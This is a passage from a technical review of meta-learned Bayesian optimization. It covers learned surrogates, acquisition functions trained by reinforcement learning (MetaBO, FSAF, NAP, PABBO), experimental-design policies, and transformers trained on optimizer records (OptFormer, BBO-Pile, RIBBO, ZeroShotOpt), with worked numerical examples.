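The paper reports speed-ups of over 50 times, but only four of its 45 comparisons, which covered three versions of entropy search on 15 tasks, exceeded that figure. All four came from two tasks with a finite candidate set. In the best case, total computing time for a run fell from 100 minutes to 1.4. On the ten tasks with continuous inputs, the speed-up was between 1.6 and about 13. The slower method was a GP that averages over many sampled kernel settings, and the paper acknowledges that its running time can change significantly with choices such as the number of samples. Saving an hour and a half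 over a whole run helps when each evaluation takes seconds, but makes little difference to a laboratory whose experiments take days.

The α-PFN's results were often as good as those of the GP versions, with exceptions on functions unlike its training data. Müller and colleagues had earlier trained a PFN to approximate another slow rule, the knowledge gradient, and it did better than EI on the four search spaces they tested, all with three or fewer variables. In both papers a formula defines the right answer, so anyone can check the network against the slow calculation.

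### Learned rules and policies

In MetaBO, a system by Volpp and colleagues, a learned network replaces the acquisition function. The system fits its GP to data by maximum likelihood, then uses reinforcement learning to train the network, which scores candidates. Replacing the network with EI would change the choices but not the GP's predictions. No slower calculation can check the network's scores, because no formula defines what they should be.

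*End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) also removes the GP. Its transformer takes the past inputs and results, the step number and the total budget, and outputs acquisition values directly. Reinforcement learning trains it to reach low regret, but this signal was too weak on its own, because a run provides new information about success only when it beats its own best value, which rarely happens. Maraval and colleagues therefore added a second loss that trains part of the network to predict held-out results from past tasks, as a surrogate would be trained, although the network has no separate surrogate.

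### A standard rule with a kernel trained for results

*End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization* (Iwata, 2021) is hard to classify under these definitions. Its method uses a GP with a deep kernel, as FSBO does, and a standard acquisition function such as EI or UCB, which makes it a learned surrogate with a fixed rule. Unlike FSBO, it trains the kernel mainly by reinforcement learning, after a first round of ordinary likelihood training. It runs whole optimizations on past tasks and measures the gap between the true maximum and the best value found at each step. It then adjusts the kernel to reduce the sum of these gaps, passing gradients back through the acquisition function and the GP.

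This changes what the GP's standard deviation means, because training can change EI's choices by changing the predictions that EI receives. In the earlier example, candidate B has an EI of 0.153 and candidate A has 0.108, so EI selects B. Suppose the trained kernel places B closer to inputs that the run has already evaluated, and B's standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while its mean stays at 0.8. B's EI drops to 0.045, and EI selects A instead. If choices like this led to better results on past tasks, training would favor the new kernel even if 0.6 was the more accurate estimate. The formula would still be ordinary EI, so a reader would probably conclude that the model was fairly sure about B.

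Iwata tested the method on a simulated recommendation problem, in which the program has ten evaluations to find a user's preferred document among 500. One comparison method had the same kernel architecture and acquisition functions but was trained only to maximize the likelihood of past results. Training for optimization performance gave a lower average gap in every case. Because the architecture and acquisition functions were the same, the improvement must have come from the training objective. The advantage was largest early in a run and almost disappeared after more evaluations. Training for optimization performance also took about seven times as long on one of the data sets (932 seconds against 131). Iwata compares gaps and training times but not the accuracy of the predictions, so it is unclear how far the kernel departed from the most accurate one.

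The GP limits how far this can go because, with the kernel fixed during a run, its standard deviations still depend only on where the evaluations were. The scores from MetaBO's network can depend on more than that.

### What the learned part was trained for

Iwata's method shows the need to ask separately which part of the optimization loop was learned and what its training rewarded. Training can reward accurate prediction, copying a rule, or good final results.

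| System | Learned part | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PFNs4BO, Müller and colleagues | Surrogate | Accurate prediction |
| HyperBO, Wang and colleagues | GP prior | Accurate prediction |
| α-PFN, Rakotoarison and colleagues | Approximation of entropy search | Copying a rule |
| MetaBO, Volpp and colleagues | Rule | Good final results |
| Deep kernel method, Iwata | GP kernel | Good final results |
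| Transformer policy, Maraval and colleagues | Whole path from data to scores | Good final results and accurate prediction |

OptFormer is a transformer trained on the records of existing optimizers, so it can choose inputs without a separate surrogate while still imitating those optimizers. IQS-BO, by Geminiani and Klein, trains a network to predict which candidate is best, so an accurate prediction is also a choice of which candidate to evaluate.

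Methods also differ in how much final optimization results influence them. Müller and colleagues chose the prior settings that ranked best on seven validation search spaces. Optimization performance therefore affected PFNs4BO, but only through a few settings that a person can read, such as the distribution of length-scales. In Iwata's method, it affected every weight in the kernel's network.

The way to check a learned method for mistakes also depends on what its training rewarded. Rogers and Ponnada could test TabPFN's uncertainty by counting how often its intervals contained the true value. The same count on Iwata's GP would measure something that the reinforcement learning never rewarded, so a poor score would not mean that training had failed. A researcher could check the predictions of Maraval and colleagues' network in this way, but accurate predictions would not show that the acquisition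 values follow from them.

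## Acquisition functions trained by reinforcement learning

The best next experiment is hard to identify because its value depends partly on how its result will inform later experiments. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of correct choices. A network makes choices, receives a reward (a number that measures how well they turned out), and adjusts its weights so that choices with high rewards become more likely. The network's way of choosing is called its policy. In Bayesian optimization, the network chooses the experiments in many short practice runs, and the reward depends on how close each run comes to the best possible value.

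### A recurrent network as the whole optimizer

These methods grew out of one trained with gradients instead of rewards. In *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to act as the optimizer. At each step, the network takes in the last input and its result, updates its memory, and outputs the next input directly, without a surrogate model or acquisition scores. It was trained on functions drawn from a Gaussian process (GP). The gradients of these functions can be computed, so the training procedure could calculate how a small change in any weight would affect every result in a run of up to 100 evaluations. Once trained, the network does not need gradients of the function it is optimizing.

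Chen and colleagues compared several training objectives, including the sum of the function values found during the run, the sum of each query's expected improvement (EI) under the GP, and the sum of the improvements that actually occurred. In a one-dimensional example, the network trained on function values explored the least and often missed the global optimum. The network trained on EI behaved most like a standard Bayesian optimization package, and the one trained on actual improvements was still exploring late in the run. The objective therefore affected how much the network explored, even though none of the networks had an exploration setting like the β in upper confidence bound (UCB).

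Volpp and colleagues used reinforcement learning because many realistic practice tasks, such as simulations and records of earlier tuning runs, provide no gradients.

### How MetaBO trains its scoring network

MetaBO, the system by Volpp and colleagues, keeps the GP and computes a score for each candidate x:

score = α(μ(x), σ(x), x, t, T)

Here μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation at x, t is the current step, T is the total budget, and α is a network with four hidden layers of 200 units. The network scores each candidate separately, with the same weights.

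The candidate set has two parts. One is a fixed grid over the whole input space, with 1,000 points for a typical two-variable problem and 10,000 for a four-variable one. The other is the best points from finer searches around the five highest-scoring grid points. The grid maintains some exploration during training, and the finer searches let the network use what it has already learned.

During training, the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next experiment at random:

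P(x) = exp(score of x) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

If the only candidates were A, with a score of 2.0, and B, with a score of 1.0, the program would choose A 73% of the time and B 27%. Because the choice is random, training also includes runs in which B goes first.

The reward after each evaluation is the negative of the regret, the gap between the true maximum and the best value found so far, so a bad result has no penalty beyond using up an evaluation. Computing this reward requires the true maximum, or an estimate of it, but only during training. Volpp and colleagues estimated it with a grid search for GP draws, and with the performance of a standard controller for the task of tuning a pendulum controller. Where they knew the maximum exactly, they used the negative logarithm of the regret, so that cutting regret from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the reward as much as cutting it from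 1 to 0.1.

An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights. It compares the rewards that followed each choice with a forecast from a second network, which receives only the step number and the budget. If runs in which the program chose B did better than the forecast, the update makes B more likely in similar situations. PPO keeps each update small by limiting how much a change in probability can improve its training objective. With MetaBO's settings, raising a probability by more than 15% brings no further improvement, so B's would go from 0.27 to about 0.31 before the program collects new runs. Later rewards count toward earlier choices, discounted by 2% per step, so a choice can become more likely because it led to better results several evaluations later. Training took between half an hour and ten hours on ten processors and one graphics card.

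At test time, the weights stay fixed and the program no longer draws inputs at random. It evaluates the input with the highest score, as it would with EI. The scores are harder to interpret than EI values. An EI of 0.153 is an average gain in the units of the experiment. Adding 5 to every MetaBO score would change neither the probabilities nor the final choice, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the other scores.

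### The Rhino experiments

To see what kind of search this training produces, Volpp and colleagues designed two families of one-dimensional functions, Rhino-1 and Rhino-2. Each function in Rhino-2 has the form:

f(x) = h exp(−(x − 0.2)² / (2 × 0.1²)) + 2 exp(−(x − h)² / (2 × 0.01²)) − 1

The first term is a wide bump at 0.2 with height h, and the second is a narrow peak at x = h. For each new function, h is a random number between 0.6 and 0.9. The peak is so narrow that a query 0.03 from its center returns −0.98, barely above the floor of −1.

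A query at 0.2 always returns h − 1, because the narrow peak is too far away to contribute. Suppose the query returns −0.25. Then h must be 0.75 and the peak must be at 0.75. A second query there returns 2 − 1 = 1.0, the maximum, so regret falls from 1.25 after the first evaluation to 0 after the second. The trained rule used this strategy, querying first near 0.2, where the maximum never lies, and then at the peak.

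The network received only the GP's predictions, not the value −0.25, which is why Geminiani and Klein do not count MetaBO as an in-context method. The result reaches the network through the GP's mean, which each observation shifts slightly even at distant inputs. Suppose the GP has a prior mean of 0 and a length-scale of 0.3. After a result of −0.25 at 0.2, its mean at 0.75 is about −0.047. If h were 0.65, the first result would be −0.35 and the mean at 0.75 would be about −0.065. The standard deviation at 0.75 is the same either way. The network must therefore give 0.75 the top score when the mean is −0.047 and a low score when it is −0.065. No general principle about exploration would produce this pattern, so the weights contain something closer to a lookup table for Rhino-2.

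Volpp and colleagues call the first query, at 0.2, non-greedy, which is true in the sense that it cannot find the peak. But 0.2 also has the highest average result across this family of functions, at −0.25. A blind guess between 0.6 and 0.9 averages about −0.83, because it nearly always misses the peak. A rule that used knowledge of the family to maximize only the first result would therefore choose 0.2 too. Rhino-2 is good evidence that training stored knowledge of the family in the weights, but weaker evidence that the network learned to plan. A wide bump one tenth as high would make a better test. The first result would then average about −0.93 and still reveal the peak, so only a rule that took the second evaluation into account would choose 0.2. A later section considers whether such behaviour would amount to having a goal.

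In Rhino-1, a wide bump of height 0.5 and a narrow peak of height 3 are always 0.4 apart, and both shift together by up to 0.2 in either direction. The trained rule first queried a place where the possible wide bumps overlap, then used the result to find the peak. One measurement does not always locate the peak. The bump's center lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and a result of 0.30 at x = 0.3 fits a bump centered at 0.2 or at 0.4, which would put the peak at 0.6 or 0.8.

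A simpler explanation of MetaBO's behaviour on other tasks would be that the network learned a map of where optima tend to lie and combined it with a standard rule. Volpp and colleagues built two such combinations by hand. In the first, they fitted a smooth density to the best inputs of 50 training tasks and added it to UCB:

score = w × density(x) + (1 − w) × UCB(x)

The second combination sometimes tried one of the best inputs from the training tasks and otherwise used EI. The settings of both combinations were tuned on the test functions, which gave them an unfair advantage. Neither did better than MetaBO on shifted and rescaled versions of three standard test functions with two or three variables. This rules out the two simplest explanations of MetaBO's results on those functions, although a more elaborate hand-built rule might match it. On Rhino-2, neither combination would have a reason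 to start at 0.2, since every training task has its best input between 0.6 and 0.9.

Some task families have no location pattern to learn. Volpp and colleagues also trained a version without the input x on GP draws with three variables, where optima could be anywhere. They applied the resulting rule unchanged to problems with four and five variables, where it did about as well as EI or better.

### FSAF: scores that estimate future reward

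Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu (2021), in *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, give the score a definite meaning. Their method, FSAF, trains a Q-network, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the program evaluates x now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The estimate should satisfy:

Q(x) = average of [reward now + γ × highest Q at the next step]

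The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, A gives a reward of −0.9 now and −0.9 from the best follow-up, and B gives −1.0 now and −0.5 from the best follow-up. Then Q is −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71 for A and −1.0 − 0.45 = −1.45 for B, so the program picks B despite its worse immediate reward. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Unlike a MetaBO score, a Q-value is a prediction, so in principle an auditor could compare it with the rewards that followed.

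FSAF's network receives the GP's mean and standard deviation, the best value so far, and the fraction of the budget used. It does not receive the candidate's location, so one network works for any number of variables, but it cannot learn to favor regions where optima tended to lie in training. Before a Rhino-2 run has any data, the GP predicts the same mean and standard deviation everywhere, so FSAF could not single out 0.2.

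FSAF adapts to each new task by changing its weights, whereas MetaBO's weights stay the same. Before optimization starts, FSAF takes a few gradient steps on a small amount of data from functions similar to the new one, a procedure called few-shot adaptation. A laboratory that used FSAF on two projects could therefore end up with two different acquisition functions, and findings about how one behaves would not automatically apply to the other.

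The obvious version of this idea failed. When Hsieh and colleagues combined a single Q-network with a standard few-shot training method, it had lower regret than EI on the training functions and much higher regret on test functions. They made three changes:

- They trained five Q-networks together, with an update that pushes their weights apart.
- They added a term that rewards agreement with a standard rule such as EI. This term stabilizes training, but the goal is still to do better than EI.
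- They replaced the loss that trains the starting weights. The program takes five gradient steps on a task, then one more, and adjusts the starting weights so that five steps land close to where six would.

Hsieh and colleagues tested FSAF with each change removed in turn. A single network did almost as well as five during training but clearly worse on test functions. Removing the term for agreement with a standard rule made training slower at first and less stable. With the usual loss for the starting weights, training made almost no progress. They acknowledge that FSAF may perform poorly if it has no data for adaptation.

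### Networks that read the data directly

MetaBO and FSAF receive past results only through the GP, so errors in the GP carry over into their choices. The neural acquisition process (NAP), a transformer by Maraval and colleagues, avoids this problem by taking the data directly as input.

Reinforcement learning alone gave this network too weak a signal, because a run rarely improves on its own best value. Maraval and colleagues prove that if the choices are random, step t sets a new record with probability 1/t, since each of the first t results is equally likely to be the best. A run of T evaluations therefore sets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T records on average, which is about 4 for 30 evaluations and 5 for 100. A good policy also sets few records, because it finds the optimum early and can't improve on it.

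They therefore also train the network to predict held-out results. They draw the examples for this at random from the past data, not from the policy's own runs, because a good policy soon evaluates mostly points near the optimum. Training on those runs would teach the network little about the rest of the space.

Maraval and colleagues also designed NAP's network so that the order of past results doesn't affect the scores and a candidate's score doesn't depend on which other candidates are on the list. EI has both properties, but an ordinary transformer doesn't have either. NAP needs a separately trained network for each search space. The computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of past results and candidates, although the researchers say it can handle around 5,000 evaluations.

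### Learning from comparisons

People are often better at comparing two options than at rating one. A GP can learn from comparisons, but the calculation has no closed form, so the software must approximate it at every step while the user waits. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) trains a transformer that takes the user's past comparisons as input and scores candidate pairs to show next. The pairs come from a finite set of inputs. A set of 256 points, for example, gives 32,640 possible pairs. Across five problems, PABBO was on average 12 times faster than the fastest GP method.

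In training, the reward is the best true value among the options shown so far. A real user never reveals this value, but it is available in training because most of the practice functions are GP draws. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true values with rankings, the results on a simple one-dimensional test function were still decent. As in NAP, the network is also trained with a prediction loss, here for predicting which of two unseen options the user would prefer. Training starts with this loss alone, on the reasoning that a policy can only choose well after the network has learned the shape of the function.

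Zhang and colleagues say that PABBO plans ahead, with a discount factor γ that controls how much the future counts. Their loss formula doesn't quite match this description, because it weights the choice at step t by γ^(t−1) times the best value found up to that step, with no term for what happens later. A small γ therefore gives more weight to early choices without making each choice more short-sighted. Their experiment is consistent with this reading, since a small γ led to faster progress at the start and worse results at the end.

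PABBO needs a large amount of training data and a separate network for each number of variables. It also has no model of the person making the comparisons. A user who gets tired or changes their mind would give answers that do not fit any of the functions PABBO trained on.

### Policies for experimental design

Learned policies developed in parallel in Bayesian experimental design, where the aim is to learn an unknown quantity θ and not to find a maximum. The usual objective is the expected information gain, where h stands for the full record of experiments and results:

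information gain = average of [log p(h | θ) − log p(h)]

Suppose θ is one of eight equally likely values, and three error-free yes-or-no tests each rule out half of the remaining values. The results have probability 1 given the true θ and 1/8 overall, so the information gain is log 8, or about 2.08. On Rhino-2, one query at 0.2 reveals h completely, so an experimental-design policy would have nothing left to do, but an optimizer would still have to query the peak.

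Foster and colleagues introduced deep adaptive design (DAD) in 2021. It trains a network on simulated experiments to choose the next design from the designs and outcomes so far. *Active Inference with People* (2026), a paper on experiments with human participants, credits DAD with doing all the heavy computation before the experiment starts and with being able to choose designs for their value over the whole sequence, not just the next step. It also warns that DAD may have trouble when designs must come from a finite list, because its training relies on gradients. Later methods such as RL-BOED use reinforcement learning instead.

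A policy trained in advance is rarely optimal for every possible experiment in practice, although in theory it could be. *Step-DAD* (2025) therefore continues to train the policy during the experiment, using the results so far. *JADAI* (2025) trains three networks together, one to summarize the record, one to choose the next design, and one to infer θ.

*TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods with the same software and found that none was best on every task. Some of the differences came from small choices in the network's design. For example, DAD's original network did not receive the step number, and adding it improved DAD substantially. When a method beats DAD as first published, part of its lead may therefore come from DAD's missing input. The paper also found that a well-tuned list of experiments, chosen before any results came in, did surprisingly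 well on several popular tasks. Adapting to the results brings little benefit on those tasks, so they are poor tests of an adaptive policy.

*Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) uses one design, POLAR, for both experimental design and Bayesian optimization. The best next experiment depends on past data only through what the data imply about the unknown quantity, so POLAR starts with a network similar to TabPFN, already trained to predict from tables of data. It adds a small policy network that takes that network's internal state for each candidate as input. The reward is information gain in experimental design and the best value found in Bayesian optimization.

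Reinforcement learning updates only POLAR's small policy network, and only a separate prediction loss updates the large network. When Huang and colleagues let the policy's training signal change the large network too, performance dropped sharply. Training the same design from scratch was much slower and gave worse results. In a task that involves locating two hidden sources in a plane from 30 noisy measurements, POLAR slightly outperformed ALINE, an earlier policy that learns prediction and choice together, while using about a hundredth of the training data.

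POLAR's training credits each choice only for the immediate increase in the objective, so it does not directly teach POLAR to plan. Huang and colleagues say that this credit is a stand-in for the full objective that makes training less noisy. The average immediate increase is EI, so the policy network is learning to choose as EI would if the predictions were perfect. On the version of Rhino-2 with a low bump, this training would favor a blind guess at the peak over the more informative query at 0.2. POLAR still reached lower regret than EI applied to the same large network, though probably not because it plans ahead. The internal state may contain information that the final prediction leaves out, or the policy network may correct for errors in the predictions.

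Two other recent methods use simulated practice differently. *Pre-training of Bayesian Optimization Algorithm through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses practice functions only to tune the parameters of a standard algorithm, so the rule that picks the experiments is still hand-written. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) removes the surrogate model from the decision and trains a transformer on simulated runs of the problem at hand, without data from related tasks. The transformer learns to continue these sequences of queries and results, and its continuation is the next experiment.

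## Transformers trained on the records of existing optimizers

Reinforcement learning needs practice problems that a network can query many thousands of times. A network can also learn from records of existing optimizers' runs. Vizier, Google's tuning service, has a database of about 750,000 such runs, averaging 300 evaluations each. The network learns by predicting which input the optimizer chose next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. This method, called behavioural cloning, needs no rewards or new evaluations.

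### Turning a run into a sequence

In *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OptFormer in this way to tune the settings of machine learning models. One of their examples is an image classifier with two settings: a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and a training method, either SGD or Adam.

The sequence starts with a text header that gives the name of the problem, the measure to maximize, the algorithm that produced the run, and the name, type and range of each setting. The evaluations follow as whole numbers from 0 to 999. The first learning rate, 0.0021, lies 83.1% of the way along its range on a logarithmic scale, so it becomes 831. SGD is the first option, so it becomes 0. The accuracy, 0.695, is the lowest in the record, so it also becomes 0. The second evaluation used a learning rate of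 0.00038, which becomes 645, and Adam, which becomes 1. Its accuracy, 0.716, is the highest in the record, so it becomes 999. The run is now 831, 0, 0, 645, 1, 999, with separator marks in between. Each number is a single token, the unit that a transformer reads and predicts. In this format, a run of 100 evaluations takes 584 tokens, compared with 8,221 for the original text.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

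loss = −Σ log P(token n | header, tokens before n)

The sum covers the settings and the results but not the separators. The network therefore learns to act as both a surrogate model, by predicting the results, and a selection policy, by predicting the settings. To propose an input, the program gives the network the header and the record so far, draws a learning rate from the predicted probabilities, and then draws a training method given that learning rate. A draw of 700 would mean a learning rate of about 0.0006.

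The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the optimizer's own frequencies. If the optimizer chose Adam in 80% of the cases with a given record, the network minimizes the loss by giving Adam a probability of 80%, whether or not Adam was a good choice. The network therefore learns to imitate the optimizer, including its randomness.

Chen and colleagues also generated 10 million runs on each of two public benchmarks, using seven known algorithms that ranged from random search to Vizier's own method, a Gaussian process (GP) with upper confidence bound (UCB). Each run's header names its algorithm, so a user can switch the trained network from one algorithm to another by changing the name. After 100 evaluations, the network's imitations closely matched most of the seven in average result and spread. The exception was Vizier's method, the most complicated, where the imitation did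 slightly worse than the original on one test function.

### BBO-Pile

The Vizier records are private, so other researchers could not repeat this work. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) released a public alternative, BBO-Pile, in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. It contains 557,100 runs of 100 evaluations each, made by running each of six optimizers on 3,095 tasks with 30 random seeds per task. Most of the tasks involve tuning machine learning models. For these, the researchers estimated each result from similar configurations in published tables instead of training the models again. The runs still took about 50,000 hours of processor time.

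The data set is less varied than its size suggests. Two benchmark collections, TabRepo and HPO-B, supply 91.4% of the tasks, and 46 of the 102 search spaces are versions of two others with one or two settings held fixed.

The six optimizers search in very different ways. For two example tasks, the last two columns of the table give the share of each optimizer's evaluations that landed in the best tenth of the search space.

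| Optimizer | How it chooses the next input | Tuning a small network | Choosing an image classifier's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws uniformly | 9% | 10% |
| TPE | Compares where good and bad results tend to lie | 19% | 43% |
| BORE | Trains a classifier to recognize good inputs | 64% | 72% |
| REA | Mutates a good member of a population and discards the oldest | 66% | 66% |
| CQR | Predicts a range for each result, draws from it, and picks the best draw | 77% | 80% |
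| HEBO | Combines several acquisition functions on a modified GP | 84% | 49% |

Klein and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 80 million parameters on 200 million to 2 billion tokens. They used a format close to OptFormer's but left out the names of the tasks, so that the networks could not memorize them.

Scaling the results creates a mismatch between training and use. In the classifier example, an accuracy of 0.716 became 999 because it was the better of two results. If the same run had later reached 0.90, the 0.716 would have become 105, and such a low number for the best result so far reveals that the run will find something better. At the start of a real run, the network receives only results scaled as in the first case, with the best one at the end of the scale. Klein and colleagues therefore cut some training runs to 5, 10, 20 or 50 evaluations before scaling them.

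They tested the copies on 60 new tasks from search spaces that the networks had seen in training, on seven search spaces that they had not seen, and on DeepAR, a separate set of tasks that involve tuning a forecasting model. In each case, they compared the progress of the copy with that of the original optimizer:

- On new tasks in familiar search spaces, the copies made by the largest model were often close to the originals. They were closest on the image classifier designs. PD1, a set of neural network tuning tasks, remained difficult for models of every size.
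- On the unseen TabRepo search space, the copies were also close. On unseen mathematical test functions such as Branin and Eggholder, the agreement was weaker. The paper suggests that these functions vary more than the tuning tasks do.
- On DeepAR, the copies followed the originals less closely along the way but ended with comparable results.

Small models captured the general behaviour of CQR and random search, but the 2-million-parameter model could not fully match CQR's early progress on one benchmark. With fewer than 800 million training tokens, even the largest model did not fully reproduce CQR on some tasks. Training on more than 1 billion tokens brought little gain. A curve fitted to all the runs gives an estimated loss of 0.79 with unlimited model size and data, and the largest model reached 0.813. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict the draws of random search.

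Two optimizers can make the same progress through different experiments, so similar progress is fairly weak evidence that a copy makes the same choices as the original. Klein and colleagues also tested this more directly. They gave an original optimizer and its copy the same 40 evaluations, drew 500 proposals from each, and compared the distribution of each setting separately. The distributions became more alike as training went on. But this comparison can miss differences in how an optimizer combines settings. For example, an optimizer that always proposes two low values or two high values could look identical to one that always pairs a low value with a high one.

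The paper states that its models are "bounded by the performance of the original optimizers", so they would need a different kind of training to find better inputs than those optimizers do. A copy could still save time when the original is slow, because the largest model takes about half a second per proposal on a high-end graphics card, whichever optimizer it copies.

### Getting beyond the teachers

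A network trained on runs from a mixture of optimizers, without their names, can do worse than the best of them. Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization* that such a network imitates the average behaviour of the optimizers, so runs made by random search lower its performance. Putting names in the header solves this only if the user knows which optimizer suits the task.

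Chen and colleagues improved on plain copying by adding a hand-written rule. The program draws 100 proposals from the network, has the network predict the result of each, and evaluates the one with the highest expected improvement (EI). This beat the plain copy and Vizier on both main benchmarks. Using EI to choose among random proposals still beat random search but did worse than the full method, so the network's proposals contributed too. Because EI accounts for only the next evaluation, *Multi-Step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* (Dery, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) added planning over several steps.

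#### Asking for low regret

Song and colleagues' method, RIBBO, labels each step of a recorded run with the regret still to come:

R_t = (y* − y_{t+1}) + … + (y* − y_T)

Here y* is the maximum of the function and T is the length of the run. Suppose the maximum is 2.0 and the results are 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The label before the first evaluation is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.5, and the following labels are 1.5, 0.6 and 0. A worse run on the same function would have higher labels. The training loss is still the error in predicting the teacher's next input, but the network now also receives the labels, so it learns which choices tend to come before high regret and which before low regret.

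At run time, the program sets the newest label to 0 to prompt the model for a choice followed by no further regret. After each result, it adds the new regret to all the earlier labels. If the first two regrets are 1.0 and 0.9, the labels are 1.0 and 0 after the first result, and 1.9, 0.9 and 0 after the second. Song and colleagues also tried choosing a starting total and subtracting each regret from it. When they started from 0, the total became negative, which never happens in training, and the search went badly.

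This calculation requires y*, which is unknown in a real experiment. In training, Song and colleagues used the best value in each task's records instead. A user with a new problem would have to guess y*, and too low a guess could again produce negative labels.

RIBBO did at least as well as the best of its seven teachers on six of eight problem families. The exceptions were a simple tuning problem with three settings and a route-planning problem with 60 variables. On the route-planning problem, a GP with EI did best, but it had supplied fewer training runs than the other teachers because it is slow. The labels clearly affected the search, since runs had higher regret when the researchers asked for a higher starting regret.

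Song and colleagues describe the label as the goal to be achieved, but training only teaches the network which inputs the teachers chose in runs that went on to have low regret. When outcomes depend partly on luck, choosing those inputs is different from minimizing expected regret. Suppose that in the records, candidate A was always followed by a regret of 0.3, while B was followed by 0 in one run out of ten and by 1.0 in the other nine. B's average regret is 0.9, three times A's. A network that had learned these records exactly would still choose B every time when asked for zero regret, because only B was ever followed by zero. Training on average reward, as in MetaBO, would favor A.

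Requesting zero regret doesn't make the network greedy from the start, however. On one test function, with the requested regret held at zero, the standard deviation of the network's proposed inputs fell from 0.37 at the first evaluation to 0.01 at the 150th. When there are few results, the maximum could still be in many places, and the optimizers whose records trained the network also spread out their choices in such situations.

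#### Asking for the best teacher's result

Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSHOTOPT*, trained a 200-million-parameter transformer on about 20 million runs. The teachers were 12 versions of Bayesian optimization, made by combining six acquisition functions with two kernels, and the tasks were artificial functions with 2 to 20 variables. Each run has a single quality label. Written for maximization, it is:

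R = √((f* − best value in the run) / (f* − median of the initial values))

f* is the best value that any of the teachers found on that function. If the initial values have a median of 0, the best teacher reached 2.0, and this run reached 1.5, R is √(0.5/2.0) = 0.5. A run that matched the best teacher has an R of 0. At run time, the program asks for R = 0 and states the budget.

A label of zero therefore means something different in each method. RIBBO's label adds up the regret of every evaluation, so a poor experiment counts against a run even if it was informative. ZeroShotOpt's label depends only on the best value in the run, so a poor but informative experiment uses up an evaluation but does not otherwise count against the run.

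A network asked for the best teacher's result could also outperform every individual teacher on average, even if it only copied what they did. Suppose one teacher scores 0.9 on smooth functions and 0.5 on jagged ones, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.7 over equal numbers of both. A network that recognized the type of function from the first few results and copied the right teacher could average close to 0.9.

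Meindl and colleagues call their method offline reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, without trying out new choices during training. As in RIBBO, though, the network learns by predicting the next token, and a run's quality affects training only through the run's label.

Two steps at run time are still hand-written. First, expected improvement (EI) picks one of four inputs that the network proposes, based on the network's predictions of their results. Second, the program has to scale the results without knowing the best achievable value. It initially reserves about half of the scale for values better than any found so far, and reduces this share to a tenth by the end of the run. This schedule worked best of the three the researchers tried, and it amounts to an assumption about how much improvement is still possible.

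### Copying evolutionary search

*Evolution Transformer* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) applied the same idea to evolution strategies, which draw a group of candidates from a normal distribution, evaluate them, and update the distribution's mean and spread to favor the better ones. The network learns to predict the teacher's updated distribution, and the loss measures the difference between the two distributions. It therefore learns from the teacher's full distribution at each step, while OptFormer learns only from the input the teacher drew.

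Training on a handful of test functions with five variables was enough to copy several teachers, and the resulting network could also train small neural networks to control simulated robots. Lange and colleagues note that the network continues the teacher's record during training but its own record in use. Small departures from the teacher's choices can therefore lead to records unlike any it was trained on. The same is true of the other networks in this section.

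They also trained a network without any teacher. The program runs many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, keeps the runs that went well, and trains the network on those. Because the network learns from the best of its own variations, its performance isn't limited by that of any existing optimizer.

### What a copy shows about its rule

The teacher's rule is a known program, but researchers have to infer the copy's rule from its behaviour. An algorithm name in the header indicates which records the network should imitate, and does not make it apply that algorithm's formula. BBO-Pile contains no runs of a GP with plain EI, so models trained on it have no basis for responding to a header naming EI. Song and colleagues did include a GP with EI among their teachers, and they trained a simplified OptFormer that receives a code for the teacher to imitate. However, training only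 rewards this model for predicting the inputs that the EI software evaluated, and does not require it to compute EI. Whether transformers carry out searches of this kind internally is a separate question.

More than one rule can fit the same records. In the earlier example with a best value of 1.0, both EI and UCB with β = 2 rank candidate B above candidate A. If all the records were like this, a network could fit them perfectly with either rule. But the two rules would rank A differently against a candidate C with a predicted mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A scores higher than C under EI (0.108 against 0.033), while C scores higher under UCB (1.40 against 1.30). A network trained without such choices could pick either candidate, even if its header specified EI.

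Records also include the software's mistakes. Meindl and colleagues generated some of their training runs with plain EI, whose vanishing gradients can leave the search for its maximum stuck at a random starting point. The record then lists that point as EI's choice, and a transformer that copies the record faithfully would learn to choose randomly in such situations. Asking the transformer for low regret may filter out some of these runs, because they tend to end with worse results.

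A copy is still easier to check than a rule like MetaBO's, because the teacher's proposal gives a right answer at every step. An auditor can give the copy and the teacher the same record and compare their proposals, as Klein and colleagues did with their 40 evaluations. They can also make up unusual records, such as one with a very large measurement error, to see whether the copy departs from the teacher.

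This check does not work for a network that is supposed to outperform the optimizers it was trained on. No existing program defines what RIBBO should choose when a user asks for zero regret. If RIBBO chooses differently from a GP with EI, its choice could be a mistake or an improvement, and a single run would not show which.

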